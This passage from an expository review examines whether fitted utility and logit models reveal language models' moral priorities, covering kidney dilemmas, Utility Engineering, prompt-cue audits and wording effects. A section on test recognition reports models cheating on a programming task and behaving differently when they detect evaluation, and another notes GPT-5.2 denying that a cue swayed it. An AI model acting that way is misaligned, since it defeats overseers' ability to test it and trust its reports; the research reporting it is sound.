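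Strict priorities like these are easy to state as rules, but a logit has no finite estimate for them. A researcher can say that DeepSeek put age before drinking, but not how many drinks would outweigh a decade of life, because no number of drinks in the design changed its answer.

The models' priorities often differed from the majority's where people disagreed with each other. In another set of scenarios, Dickerson and colleagues found that most models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had been waiting. Models and people nearly always agreed in easy cases, where one patient was better placed on every attribute.

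The models rarely chose options that expressed indecision. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in most scenarios, but the models hardly ever did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found almost the reverse. They tested 12 newer models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 configurations. The models could give a kidney to Patient A, give it to Patient B, or decide at random. Patient A had no history of unhealthy behaviour, while Patient B had drunk heavily, used drugs or smoked. In an earlier study that gave people the same scenarios, 67.6% chose Patient A. The models chose A only 9.4% of the time with reasoning and 24.7% without it. Nearly all their other answers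 were to decide at random.

The models rated Patient B about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, at 4.43 out of 5 against 4.42. But they rated it more unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9 for people.

Models rejected the coin in the earlier study but chose it in the later one. The phrase "flip a coin" is not the reason, because Hosseini and colleagues tried that wording and still got random allocation. They point instead to their scenario, in which the two patients were medically equivalent and differed only in blame. In the earlier study, a model could have read heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant might fail. If so, a single priority, such as medical benefit, could explain both results, and a weight on "drinking" would not describe that priority well. The two studies also tested different models, which may account for some of the contrast.

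Training can quickly change these priorities, whatever they are. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four small open-weight models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best model, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 58% of those people's other decisions before tuning and 77% after. A decision tree fitted to the same data predicted 78%. The tuned models also began to choose the coin flip, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had made a definite choice.

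### Could one utility function explain the choices?

A logit assumes that the chooser has a utility function of a particular shape. Economists have a more general test of whether any utility function could have produced a set of choices. Seror (2025) applied this test to 39 language models in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*.

An invented survey shows how the test works. A respondent rates two statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and has a budget of 6 points for agreement. In round 1, each step of agreement uses 2 points for the first statement and 1 for the second. The respondent answers (3, 0), which uses the whole budget. The answer (0, 3) would have used only 3 points. If the respondent always prefers more agreement, they must prefer (3, 0) to (0, 3).

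In round 2 the prices swap, and the respondent answers (0, 3). Now (3, 0) would have cost only 3 points, so the respondent must prefer (0, 3). No utility function that rises with agreement can produce both choices.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that arise over longer chains of choices. If the choices show that a respondent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, no choice may show that the respondent strictly prefers Z to X. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that consumer choices satisfy this condition if and only if some utility function could have produced them.

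Real choosers usually break the rule somewhere, so economists measure how badly they break it. Under the critical cost efficiency index, a choice counts as evidence against another answer only if that answer cost at most a fraction *e* of the budget. The index is the largest *e* at which no contradiction remains, so perfectly consistent choices score 1. The invented survey scores 0.5 because each rejected answer cost half the budget.

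Seror used five statements about whether it is morally acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, to let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient, to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society, to risk harm to a few to save many, and to restrict autonomy for the general welfare. Each model first answered freely and then went through 160 rounds with a budget of 12. In each round, movement on one statement used twice as much of the budget as movement on the others.

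The starting point also changed between rounds. In some rounds the model began from full disagreement with every statement, and in others from full agreement with some or all of them, so that it had to spend points to disagree. Combining the 32 starting points with the five sets of prices gives the 160 rounds. Seror listed 100 randomly selected valid answers in each round and asked the model to choose one, so that it didn't have to do any arithmetic.

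Because the lists are short, a model's favourite answer might be missing, and then even a perfectly consistent chooser could appear to contradict itself. Seror therefore compared each model's index with those of 1,000 artificial datasets of random choices from the same lists. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 50 of the 1,000 did at least as well.

Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5% level: an experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Sonnet, the January 2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 1.5 110B, Llama 3.2 1B and Mixtral 8x22B. The first two also passed at the 1% level. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 5% level, so the group did better than chance. But the other 32 models failed, including GPT-4o and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 that Xu and colleagues studied.

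Even the models that passed scored only between 0.33 and 0.42, lower than the contradictory respondent in the invented survey. Seror warns against taking these numbers literally, because the incomplete lists push them down. Consistency did not increase with capability. The small Llama 3.2 1B passed, but the much larger Llama 3.1 405B failed, with 88% of the random datasets matching or beating its score. The result for GPT-4 Turbo looks fragile. Only 2% of random datasets did as well as the January 2024 preview, but 16% did as well as "gpt-4-turbo-preview", which was OpenAI's other name for the same version at the time.

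Seror also fitted a utility function to each of the seven models that passed. The models' estimated preferred answers lay between 2.2 and 3.1 on the 0-to-5 scale, which Seror describes as close to neutral. This is weak evidence of a moderate outlook, because the design treats agreement and disagreement almost symmetrically and random choices would also average near the middle.

The other 32 models may have moral priorities that this test did not detect, since comparing a hundred lists of five numbers is a strange and difficult task. Several models chose "Option 1" throughout, and one described its answer as "just a random selection". The same models might be much more consistent when choosing between two patients.

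### Utility Engineering

The best-known argument that language models have real values rests on simpler questions. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which one the model would prefer. They presented the pairs in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

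To these answers they fitted a Thurstonian model, an older relative of the logit. It gives each event a utility that varies around a mean μ with variance σ², following a normal distribution instead of the logit's Gumbel distribution. The probability of choosing event 1 over event 2 is then:

$$P_{12}=\Phi(d/s),\qquad d=\mu_1-\mu_2,\qquad s^2=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *d* is the gap between the two means, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. If two events have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first 84% of the time. As in the Bradley-Terry model, each event has its own utility, which is not broken down into attributes.

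More capable models, as measured by MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had more coherent preferences. They gave firmer answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three events formed a preference cycle, compared with 25% for random choices.

Some models kept answering "A" whichever event was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it cannot declare a tie. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. Averaging over both orders treats such cases as 50–50 preferences, which improved the fit of the utilities across many models. A bias towards one letter can therefore coexist with sensible preferences, but they can only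 be detected if the options are presented in both orders.

The utilities also predicted some of the models' answers to open questions, not only their choices between A and B. When asked questions such as which painting from a museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

The most widely discussed results were about "exchange rates" between lives. For each country *X*, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* people:

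$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

Setting the curves for two countries equal gives the number of lives in one that balances a given number in the other. By this calculation, GPT-4o's exchange rate is about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Such an exchange rate needs the same care as any trade-off with a small denominator. If two countries have the same *a*, the rate is *e* raised to the power of (the difference in *b* divided by *a*), so a rate of ten requires a difference in *b* of only 2.3 times *a*.

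### Tougher tests of coherence

One reply, *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), examined the effect of forcing a choice. It had models rate the same countries on a scale, once with a neutral midpoint and once without. The models ranked some countries' lives above others when there was no midpoint, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found, but gave more uniform scores when there was one. The ranking might therefore reflect how a model breaks ties, which it could do consistently without valuing some lives ten times as much as others.

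Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, asked whether preferences stay consistent when the options change slightly. They took 100 of the original statements, wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers one version to an unrelated statement should also prefer every more attractive version to it, so it should never choose the versions less often as they become more attractive.

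Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the ladders passed on average. When the same models compared the versions directly, they ordered them correctly 97.3% of the time, so they had not misunderstood the ladders. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. With reasoning turned off, the pass rate was 25% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54% for the larger Mini and 41% for the full GPT-5.4. Turning reasoning on raised all three, to 58%, 74% and 59%.

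The test is strict in that a dip from 0.50 to 0.48 at a single step counts as a failure. Even so, a curve that never fell could account for 93% of the variation in a typical ladder, so the models' choices mostly shifted in the right direction. The test is also lenient, because a model that doesn't respond to the differences between versions produces a flat curve, which passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80% with reasoning, but its curves were notably flat, and only 58% of them had a statistically clear upward trend.

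Ajayi and colleagues also found that coherence varied a lot by subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on statements about lives and species but only 39% on personal freedom. Moral Machine dilemmas are closer to the first group, which may partly explain their tidy results.

Numerical answers raise similar doubts. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) examines models' estimates of how much a particular person would pay for something. If the person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, $20 should compensate them for swapping the first for the second. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them faithfully. Because the models were judging someone else's preferences, these results are only indirect evidence about the models' own priorities.

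### From consistent choices to priorities

Even if a model passed every test of coherence, that would be far from enough to show that it has the kind of priorities that help predict its behaviour.

A chooser that always picked the option that came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle. A utility function would fit its choices perfectly and predict every new one, but this would not show that it valued those options more. In a choice experiment with balanced attributes, its weights on age, number and law would all be close to zero. Weights far from zero in such an experiment are better evidence of priorities than consistency alone, because they show that the model's answers depend on morally relevant words.

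Fitted weights do not show that the model contains a utility function or uses one. Mazeika and colleagues report estimating the fitted utilities from the internal activity of large models, but a network can contain information that it does not use when choosing. Seror cautiously describes the models that passed as behaving "as if guided by" stable preferences.

It is easier to test whether fitted preferences affect what a model does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first used the method from *Utility Engineering* to fit seven models' utilities for outcomes such as saving lives in various countries and enacting various policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, a strong result for the stable-priorities view.

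They then gave the models ordinary writing tasks: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. That outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. A panel of three AI judges compared the results without knowing which version had produced each one.

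Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The tasks did leave room for improvement, since work won 76.8% of the time when the prompt simply urged the model to do its best. The promised outcomes also had some effect, since work that would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5% of the time against work with no stated outcome.

This is a serious problem for the claim that fitted utilities are goals a model pursues. It is less of a problem for the more modest claim that they describe how a model decides when asked. A model might choose consistently between outcomes without working harder for the ones it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that preferences carried over to donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

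Choosing whom a car should hit is more like giving advice than writing a better essay, so fitted moral weights may carry over from written answers to actions better than the competition results suggest. To test this, researchers would need to fit the weights to a model's answers to written dilemmas, then check them against the same model's actions when driving a simulated car. Takemoto's group tested its models only on written dilemmas.

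## The view that fitted weights depend on how the question is asked

When a researcher reports that youth has a weight of 0.5 in a language model's choices, the number comes from answers to a particular prompt with particular options. On a second view of fitted models, the weight describes the combination of language model, prompt and options. Another prompt could give the same language model a different weight, even one with the opposite sign.

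This claim is stronger than the claim that the answers are noisy. Noise makes a weight less certain, and a researcher can reduce that uncertainty by collecting more answers. If the prompt itself changes the weight, more answers to the same prompt only give a more precise estimate of the weight for that prompt. The claim is also compatible with consistent choices, because a language model's preferences could be coherent under each prompt but differ between prompts.

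### Adding one sentence to the prompt

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that kept the dilemma the same and added a short cue. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five language models which of two groups they would prefer to save from death. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B. Each group had one to ten members, and the groups differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness.

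Each model answered every dilemma with no cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue favouring the other. In one of the seven kinds of cue, the user said, "I personally would prefer to save" one of the groups. In three others, the user said they would be happy if the model favoured that group, cited a survey, or vaguely remembered hearing that people favoured it. Another was a statement that a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant would favour the group, and another assigned the model the role of a group member. The seventh was longer and included three sample answers that chose to save the favoured group even though it was smaller. The researchers asked each question eight times, four with the options in each order, so that a fixed preference for the first option would cancel out.

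They then applied the same method to two existing benchmarks, BBQ and DailyDilemmas. BBQ tests whether a model associates traits with social groups. The team used its questions about age and about rich and poor people, and removed the answer "unknown" so that the model had to pick someone. DailyDilemmas contains everyday moral conflicts. For these conflicts, the cues favoured a value rather than a group of people.

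| | Life-saving choices | BBQ | DailyDilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in choice rate with a cue (percentage points) | 15.0 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| Average shift when repeating the question without a cue (percentage points) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Conditions that looked neutral but had a significant asymmetry | 44.4% | 39.3% | 8.8% |
| Significant effects that ran opposite to the cue | 17.7% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

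The cues shifted the answers 5 to 14 times as much as simply repeating the question did. The most extreme shift was in DeepSeek without reasoning, which chose one age group in 47% of its answers to a set of BBQ questions. Adding the sentence about a helpful and thoughtful assistant changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on which group the sentence named.

A shift of 15 points from a rate of 50% adds 0.62 to the log-odds, which is large compared with typical attribute weights. In the invented logit used earlier, saving the younger group had a weight of 0.5 and each extra person a weight of 0.8, so youth was worth as much as 0.625 of an extra person. A cue this strong in favour of the young would raise the weight on youth to 1.12, or 1.4 people. The opposite cue would lower it to −0.12, which is a slight preference for the old.

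Some of these changes are reasonable, because a user who states a preference gives the model a reason to follow it. But prompts in real use often contain the user's opinions, so a single weight on youth still cannot describe how the model treats youth across prompts.

### What a neutral answer can hide

Suppose two language models each save the young in half of their answers without a cue. A cue for the young raises the first model's rate to 73%, and a cue for the old lowers it only to 45%. The second model responds equally to both cues. A logit fitted to the answers without cues would give both models a weight of zero on youth, although they would behave differently with users who expressed opinions.

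Blandfort and colleagues measure this asymmetry in log-odds. In the example, the cue for the young adds 1.0 to the log-odds of saving the young, and the cue for the old adds 0.2 to the log-odds of saving the old, so the asymmetry is 0.8. If every model responded symmetrically, about 5% of conditions would show a significant asymmetry by chance. The observed share was about 40% in the life-saving choices and BBQ. After a correction for the number of tests, the shares were 43.0% and 28.6%, respectively.

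The DailyDilemmas figure fell from 8.8% to 3.4% after the same correction, which leaves little evidence of hidden asymmetry in that benchmark. A 50% rate is also harder to interpret as neutral there, because the two options are different actions rather than the same rescue applied to two groups.

A strong preference without cues did not reliably indicate how a model would respond when cues were added. It accounted for at most 17% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry. In BBQ, models were easier to push away from their initial preference, while in the life-saving choices they were easier to push further towards it.

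Some cues backfired. DeepSeek, with reasoning, usually saved six old people over five young people. After a cue in favour of the old, it saved the young in six of eight answers. This is a small sample, and significant backfires were rare for DeepSeek overall. They were common for GPT-5.2 without reasoning, making up about three-quarters of the significant effects in both the life-saving choices and BBQ. GPT-5.2 usually denied afterwards that the cue had affected its choice.

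When a cue backfired, models that wrote out their reasoning often raised objections about fairness or discrimination. A cue in favour of one nationality, for example, could lead a model to treat the question as a test of prejudice and compensate. A logit with one weight for the cue would not capture this, because the same cue can shift two models' choices in opposite directions.

In the life-saving choices, reasoning reduced the effect of emotional appeals, stated preferences and assigned roles by 65% on average. But it more than tripled the effect of the three sample answers, both in those choices and in BBQ. The reasoning text suggests that models treated the samples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow. A researcher who includes sample answers only to show the required format may therefore be changing the fitted weights.

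### The price of a hotel room

Prompts have similar effects on choices that don't involve morality. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* asked Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel on a user's behalf. The 240 pairs of rooms varied in price and six other features, such as a harbour view or access to the hotel's club. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on price gives the model's implied willingness to pay for that feature in Hong Kong dollars.

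The researchers ran every pair in both orders. Llama and Gemini significantly favoured option A in both runs, and GPT-4o significantly favoured option B in one. The published coefficients imply that being option A was worth about HK$960 to Llama in the original order and HK$660 in the swapped order, for rooms that cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200. Gemini's constant was larger than Llama's, but its weight on price was so much larger that being option A was worth only HK$100 to HK$150.

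In the original prompt, club access included "extra services such as breakfast and evening cocktails served in the panoramic restaurant". Llama's implied value for club access was HK$1,874 with this explanation and HK$864 without it. Describing the harbour view's sunsets and famous people's boats roughly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models.

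The club result is weaker evidence of instability than it seems, because the longer text described a better product. People would pay more for a club known to serve breakfast. The sunsets and boats, though, are closer to pure advertising. A moral dilemma could have a similar difference in detail if it described one group as "two children" and the other as "two retired teachers on their way home".

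The user's history had even larger effects. When the prompt included three earlier bookings in which the user had chosen the more expensive room, the value of club access rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. When the user was a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's value for club access was HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. This figure is so high mainly because the weight on price, which is the denominator, was close to zero. The student on a tight budget, mentioned earlier, had the opposite effect and produced separation in Gemini's choices.

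All these prompts told the model to decide for a user, so it was right to respond to information about that user. The weights describe the choices a model makes for a particular kind of customer. Moral weights may likewise describe the choices a model makes in the role a prompt gives it, such as a car's decision-maker, an ethics expert or a doctor.

### Rewording the moral question

Changes in wording that carry no information can alter a model's answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas. Oh and Demberg repeated Takemoto's experiment with a small version of Llama 2 and closely reproduced his results. They then replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" in the same 50,000 scenarios. Nearly every valid answer became "(B)", and almost all the model's apparent preferences reversed.

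A fixed answer produces average effects of zero only if the cases are balanced, and here they were not. For each of the six main attributes, such as age and number, each level appeared about three times as often in one case as in the other. A model that always gave the same answer would therefore seem to have a preference of around 50 percentage points on all six. The fixed order in the GPT-4 study did not distort its attribute weights in this way.

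Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios with balanced cases and tested more models. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of their answers, and many attributes had almost no effect on their choices. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still had clear preferences on several attributes, but these often differed from the ones Takemoto reported.

Even the larger models were sensitive to wording. For Llama 3.1 70B, turning the instruction to answer in one word into a question changed 11% of the choices. Asking which case was "better for you" instead of "better for autonomous driving" changed 14%, and labeling the cases with letters instead of numbers changed 20%. Swapping the two case numbers while keeping the descriptions in the same order changed 37%. For the small Llama 2, just turning the instruction into a question changed 69%.

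Because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6, some choices would have changed even if the same wording had been repeated. The 11% may be partly noise, but the 37% is much harder to explain that way. Even when rewording does affect the answers, the fitted weights may stay nearly the same if it changes only a few close decisions in each direction. Checking this requires fitting the logit separately to each wording and comparing the weights.

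Asking whom to harm instead of whom to save is a larger change. If a model had one utility for each person, it would save the person with the highest utility and sacrifice the one with the lowest. Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026), in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, tested this by giving nine models four dilemmas, each with three people who differed in one or two characteristics. The models had to choose whom to drive home in the snow, whom to rescue from the sea, whom to throw out of a sinking balloon, and whom to hit with a car.

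The models' preferences were similar in the two helping dilemmas but not in the two harming ones. In the balloon dilemma, they mostly chose to throw out the 70-year-old and the person in luxurious clothes. In the car dilemma, they mostly chose to hit the 8-year-old and the modestly dressed person.

The order of the options might explain this reversal. The study lists ages from 8 to 70 and clothing from "modest" to "luxury". If the prompts listed the people in the same order, the models could simply have favoured the last person in one dilemma and the first in the other. Xu, Zhu and Yan acknowledge that they did not vary their prompts, so the contrast between saving and harming needs a test with the order shuffled.

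Telling a model which ethical theory to follow changes its choices in predictable ways. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 trolley problems, in which the model decides whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley. The instructions described the model as an ethics expert and gave it either no philosophy or one of nine. With no philosophy, the models pulled the lever 66% of the time. The rate was 82% under utilitarianism, which aims for the best total outcome, 37% under obeying the law, and 31% under loyalty to family.

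These results show that the models can follow instructions, not that their priorities are unstable. A person told to argue as a utilitarian would also give different answers. Still, a weight fitted under one of these instructions would be of little use for predicting the model's choices under another. The overall rate does not measure willingness to sacrifice a person, because the 27 problems include lobsters, robots and bribes as well as the classic choice between one life and five.

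### Adding a way out

A forced choice shows which of two options a model prefers, but not whether it would accept either if there were a third. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 307 dilemmas based on film plots and on situations that an AI system might face. They added two options to each pair, a compromise that preserved something from both sides and a reframed option that changed the terms of the conflict. Fifteen models and a group of people answered both the two-option and the four-option versions. The researchers tested the models with five differently worded prompts and with the options in shuffled order.

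People and most of the models chose the compromise more often than any other option. The models chose one of the added options 41% of the time in dilemmas where people had written them, and 82% of the time where GPT-5 had. Human respondents chose them at almost the same rate in both cases, 60% and 62%. The two sets contained different dilemmas, so the comparison does not prove that authorship caused the gap. But it suggests that a compromise's wording may affect how much it appeals to a language model, in which case the size of the effect depends on the prompt. Choi and colleagues also warn that their instructions stressed feasibility and resolving conflicts, which may have favoured the added options.

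In a basic logit, a new option can take answers from the old ones, but the odds between the old ones must stay the same. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time, and half of its answers move to a compromise when one is added. The logit predicts 30% for A and 20% for B, which keeps the odds between them at 1.5. If the result were 15% for A and 35% for B, the compromise would have reversed the model's preference between A and B, and weights fitted to the two-option version would be misleading for the three-option one. Buchanan and Foster found shifts of this kind when they added an inferior investment portfolio.

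The effect of adding options also depends on the subject of the dilemma. In the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, people and models rarely chose either of the added options. A car with failed brakes may leave less room for compromise than a family quarrel, so forcing a choice may distort Moral Machine results less than results for everyday conflicts.

### When the model recognises a test

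A prompt can also reveal that the question is a test. Most moral dilemmas do this even when researchers don't intend it, because few real users ask whether a car should kill three elderly pedestrians or three younger passengers.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One difficulty in testing a model is that it may recognise the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that models often recognise in writing that they are being evaluated, guess at the purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response. It is less clear how much this recognition matters.

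At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

A forum post gives a different result for one recent model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a programming task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but had little effect on Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author tested only one task and describes the work as very tentative.

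None of this involves choosing whom to save, so it does not show that recognising a test changes moral weights. But it suggests that if the model's guess about the purpose of the test matters more than the mere fact of being tested, a dilemma that contrasts "three men" with "three women" may produce different weights from one that mentions gender among many other details. The direct contrast makes it fairly obvious that the test is about bias. The fairness objections that accompanied the backfires in Blandfort and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation.

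A researcher could test this view by varying the purpose stated in the prompt. One version might describe the question as a test of fairness between groups, another as a test of saving the most lives, and a third might give no purpose. If the weight on gender shrinks only in the first version, it depends partly on how the model interprets the test's purpose.

### Measuring the effect of the prompt

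The best reply to this evidence is that researchers can measure these shifts too, just as they can measure how a drug's effect changes with the dose. The shifts are regular enough for this. When Blandfort and colleagues repeated a question without a cue, their results moved by only one to three points, so each prompt had its own fairly stable effect.

Some models are also much less sensitive than others. In the hotel study, three rewordings of the prompt, a new set of room pairs and a higher temperature all left Gemini's implied prices largely unchanged. GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama's varied most, with some becoming negative. How much the fitted weights depend on the prompt therefore varies by model, and a good experiment can estimate this for each one.

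Such an experiment would present each dilemma in several wordings, with the options in both orders and the labels assigned both ways, and would ask each version more than once. With five wordings, each dilemma has 20 versions (5 × 2 × 2). Asking each version four times gives 80 answers per dilemma, so 500 dilemmas need 40,000 answers, fewer than Takemoto collected from several models in 2023. A researcher with a smaller budget can use a random selection of versions for each dilemma.

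The logit then includes terms for the prompt as well as for the dilemma:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})}=a+b\,\ell+c\,k+(\beta_n+u_{n,w})\,n+(\beta_y+u_{y,w})\,y$$

Here *n* is the number of extra people that the first option saves, and *y* is 1 if the first option saves the younger group, −1 if the second does, and 0 if the ages match. The variable *ℓ* is 1 if the first option is labelled "A" and −1 if it is labelled "B". The variable *k* is 1 if the prompt contains a cue that favours the first option, −1 if the cue favours the second, and 0 if there is no cue.

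Here *a* measures the preference for whichever option comes first, *b* the preference for the letter A, and *c* the strength of the cue. The weights β are averages over the wordings, and each *u* is the amount by which wording *w* raises or lowers a weight. Cues often have asymmetric effects, so it is usually better to replace *c* with separate coefficients for cues that favour the young and cues that favour the old. The preference for the first option may also differ between wordings.

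Suppose the weight on youth is 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 in three wordings. The average of 0.50 describes all of them well. If the weights were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the average would be the same, but its standard error as an estimate for wordings in general would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03. Reducing that error would require more wordings, because even a million more answers to the same three would not lower it.

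Researchers should compare trade-offs as well as weights, because a wording that doubles every weight makes the model more decisive but leaves the trade-offs unchanged. If the wording doubles only the weight on youth, the value of youth rises from 0.625 of a person to 1.25 people, which changes the trade-off between youth and the number of people.

A demanding test is to fit the logit to answers from four wordings of the question and use it to predict the answers to the fifth. The weights carry over to new ways of asking the question if the logit predicts these answers nearly as well as it predicts answers to new dilemmas in the first four wordings. Much worse predictions mean that the weights depend largely on the prompts used to fit them.

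### What a balanced design leaves in place

Balancing the order cannot recover preferences that never affect a model's choices. In the hotel study, Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room. Showing every pair in both orders would correctly reduce its other fitted weights to zero, but the researcher would still not know what the model would choose if position had no influence.

The design also cannot measure the effect of anything that stays the same in every version. If all the prompts are in English, require one of two answers and look like a test, the weights apply only under those conditions. A researcher can vary the language or add a third option, but some features will always stay fixed. The appearance of a test is especially hard to remove, because a dilemma with exact numbers and neatly matched groups looks artificial however it is worded. Placing the choice inside a longer task would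 make it more natural, but would also add details that might themselves affect the answer.

Before calling a shift in the answer a flaw in the model, the researcher has to judge which changes to the prompt ought to leave the answer alone. This judgement cannot be made statistically. Replacing "Case 1" with "(A)" clearly should not affect the answer, while telling the model that the user can afford any room clearly should. A survey of public opinion is a less clear case, since some people think that it should count in a moral decision and others do not.

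Finally, an average over prompts depends on the mix of prompts, just as an AMCE depends on the mix of scenarios. A prompt without any cue is only one of the possible prompts, and there is no reason to treat the weights fitted to it as the model's true weights. If a hospital wants to know how a model would choose between patients, the most useful prompts to test are the ones its doctors would type, including their opinions about who should come first.

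## The view that a fitted model only summarises behaviour

On the most cautious view of fitted models, a logit or a decision tree is a short description of which choices go with which attributes. Even if a logit's weights stayed the same under every prompt that a hospital's doctors might type, the logit could predict a language model's choices between patients very well and still be wrong about how the language model arrives at them.

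### Models of human experts

Psychologists had this argument about people long before language models existed. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, describes a judge who rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each. A weighted sum of the nine correlated 0.95 with the ratings. Hoffman collected a second set of ratings several days later to check the judge's consistency, which was only 0.88. Allowing for that inconsistency, the weighted sum left almost none of the variation in the ratings unexplained. For another judge, it left about 18% unexplained.

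Hoffman warned that even perfect prediction would not reveal the mental process. If a judge's ratings always equal X + Y, where X and Y are two positive test scores, they also always equal the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY. No rating could show which formula the judge used, or whether the judge used either. Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures, so their chemical formula cannot distinguish them.

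A regression can give weight to information that the judge never saw. In one of Hoffman's examples, the judgments correlate at 0.4 with one score and zero with another, and the two scores correlate at 0.707 with each other. The regression gives the second score a weight of −0.566, whether or not the judge saw it. A full factorial design prevents this for its original attributes.

Hoffman also tested a psychologist's description of his own method. "Psychologist D" judged how sociable people were from eight personality scores. He said he looked for patterns, and that some scores mattered only in pairs or when they were extreme. Hoffman turned this description into a formula and fitted its weights to D's ratings. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the ratings, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum, so the description did not help to predict D's judgments. D may still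 have looked for patterns, since the formula was only one attempt to express what he said.

Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan reviewed the success of linear models in 1974, and Dawes (1979) explains in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that these models work well when raising the value of an attribute always moves the judgment in the same direction, whatever the values of the other attributes. In a moral dilemma, for example, saving an extra person would never count against an option. A weighted sum can approximate many relationships of this kind, even when they are not linear.

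A linear model does not always fit people's judgments best. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed a classic set of clinicians' judgments of mental disorder. Models that took account of how widely a patient's test scores varied fitted better than the linear model, and the departures from linearity made psychological sense. However, *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Brehmer and colleagues in which such departures typically explained little of the variation in people's judgments.

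Other psychologists built rule-based models from what experts said while thinking aloud. In 1979 Hillel Einhorn, Don Kleinmuntz and Benjamin Kleinmuntz compared these models with regression and argued that both can describe the same judge at different levels of detail. The rules describe the steps a judge takes in a single case, and the regression weights show the trade-offs those steps produce over many cases, so a good regression fit is not evidence against the rules.

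### The lens model

Much of this research used the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model. A doctor cannot see a disease directly and has to infer it from cues, such as a temperature or a blood test. The researcher fits one weighted sum that predicts the disease from the cues, and another that predicts the doctor's judgments from the same cues. *Determinants of linear judgment*, a review of lens model studies, writes the judge's side as:

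$$Y_s=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_{s,j}X_j+\varepsilon_s$$

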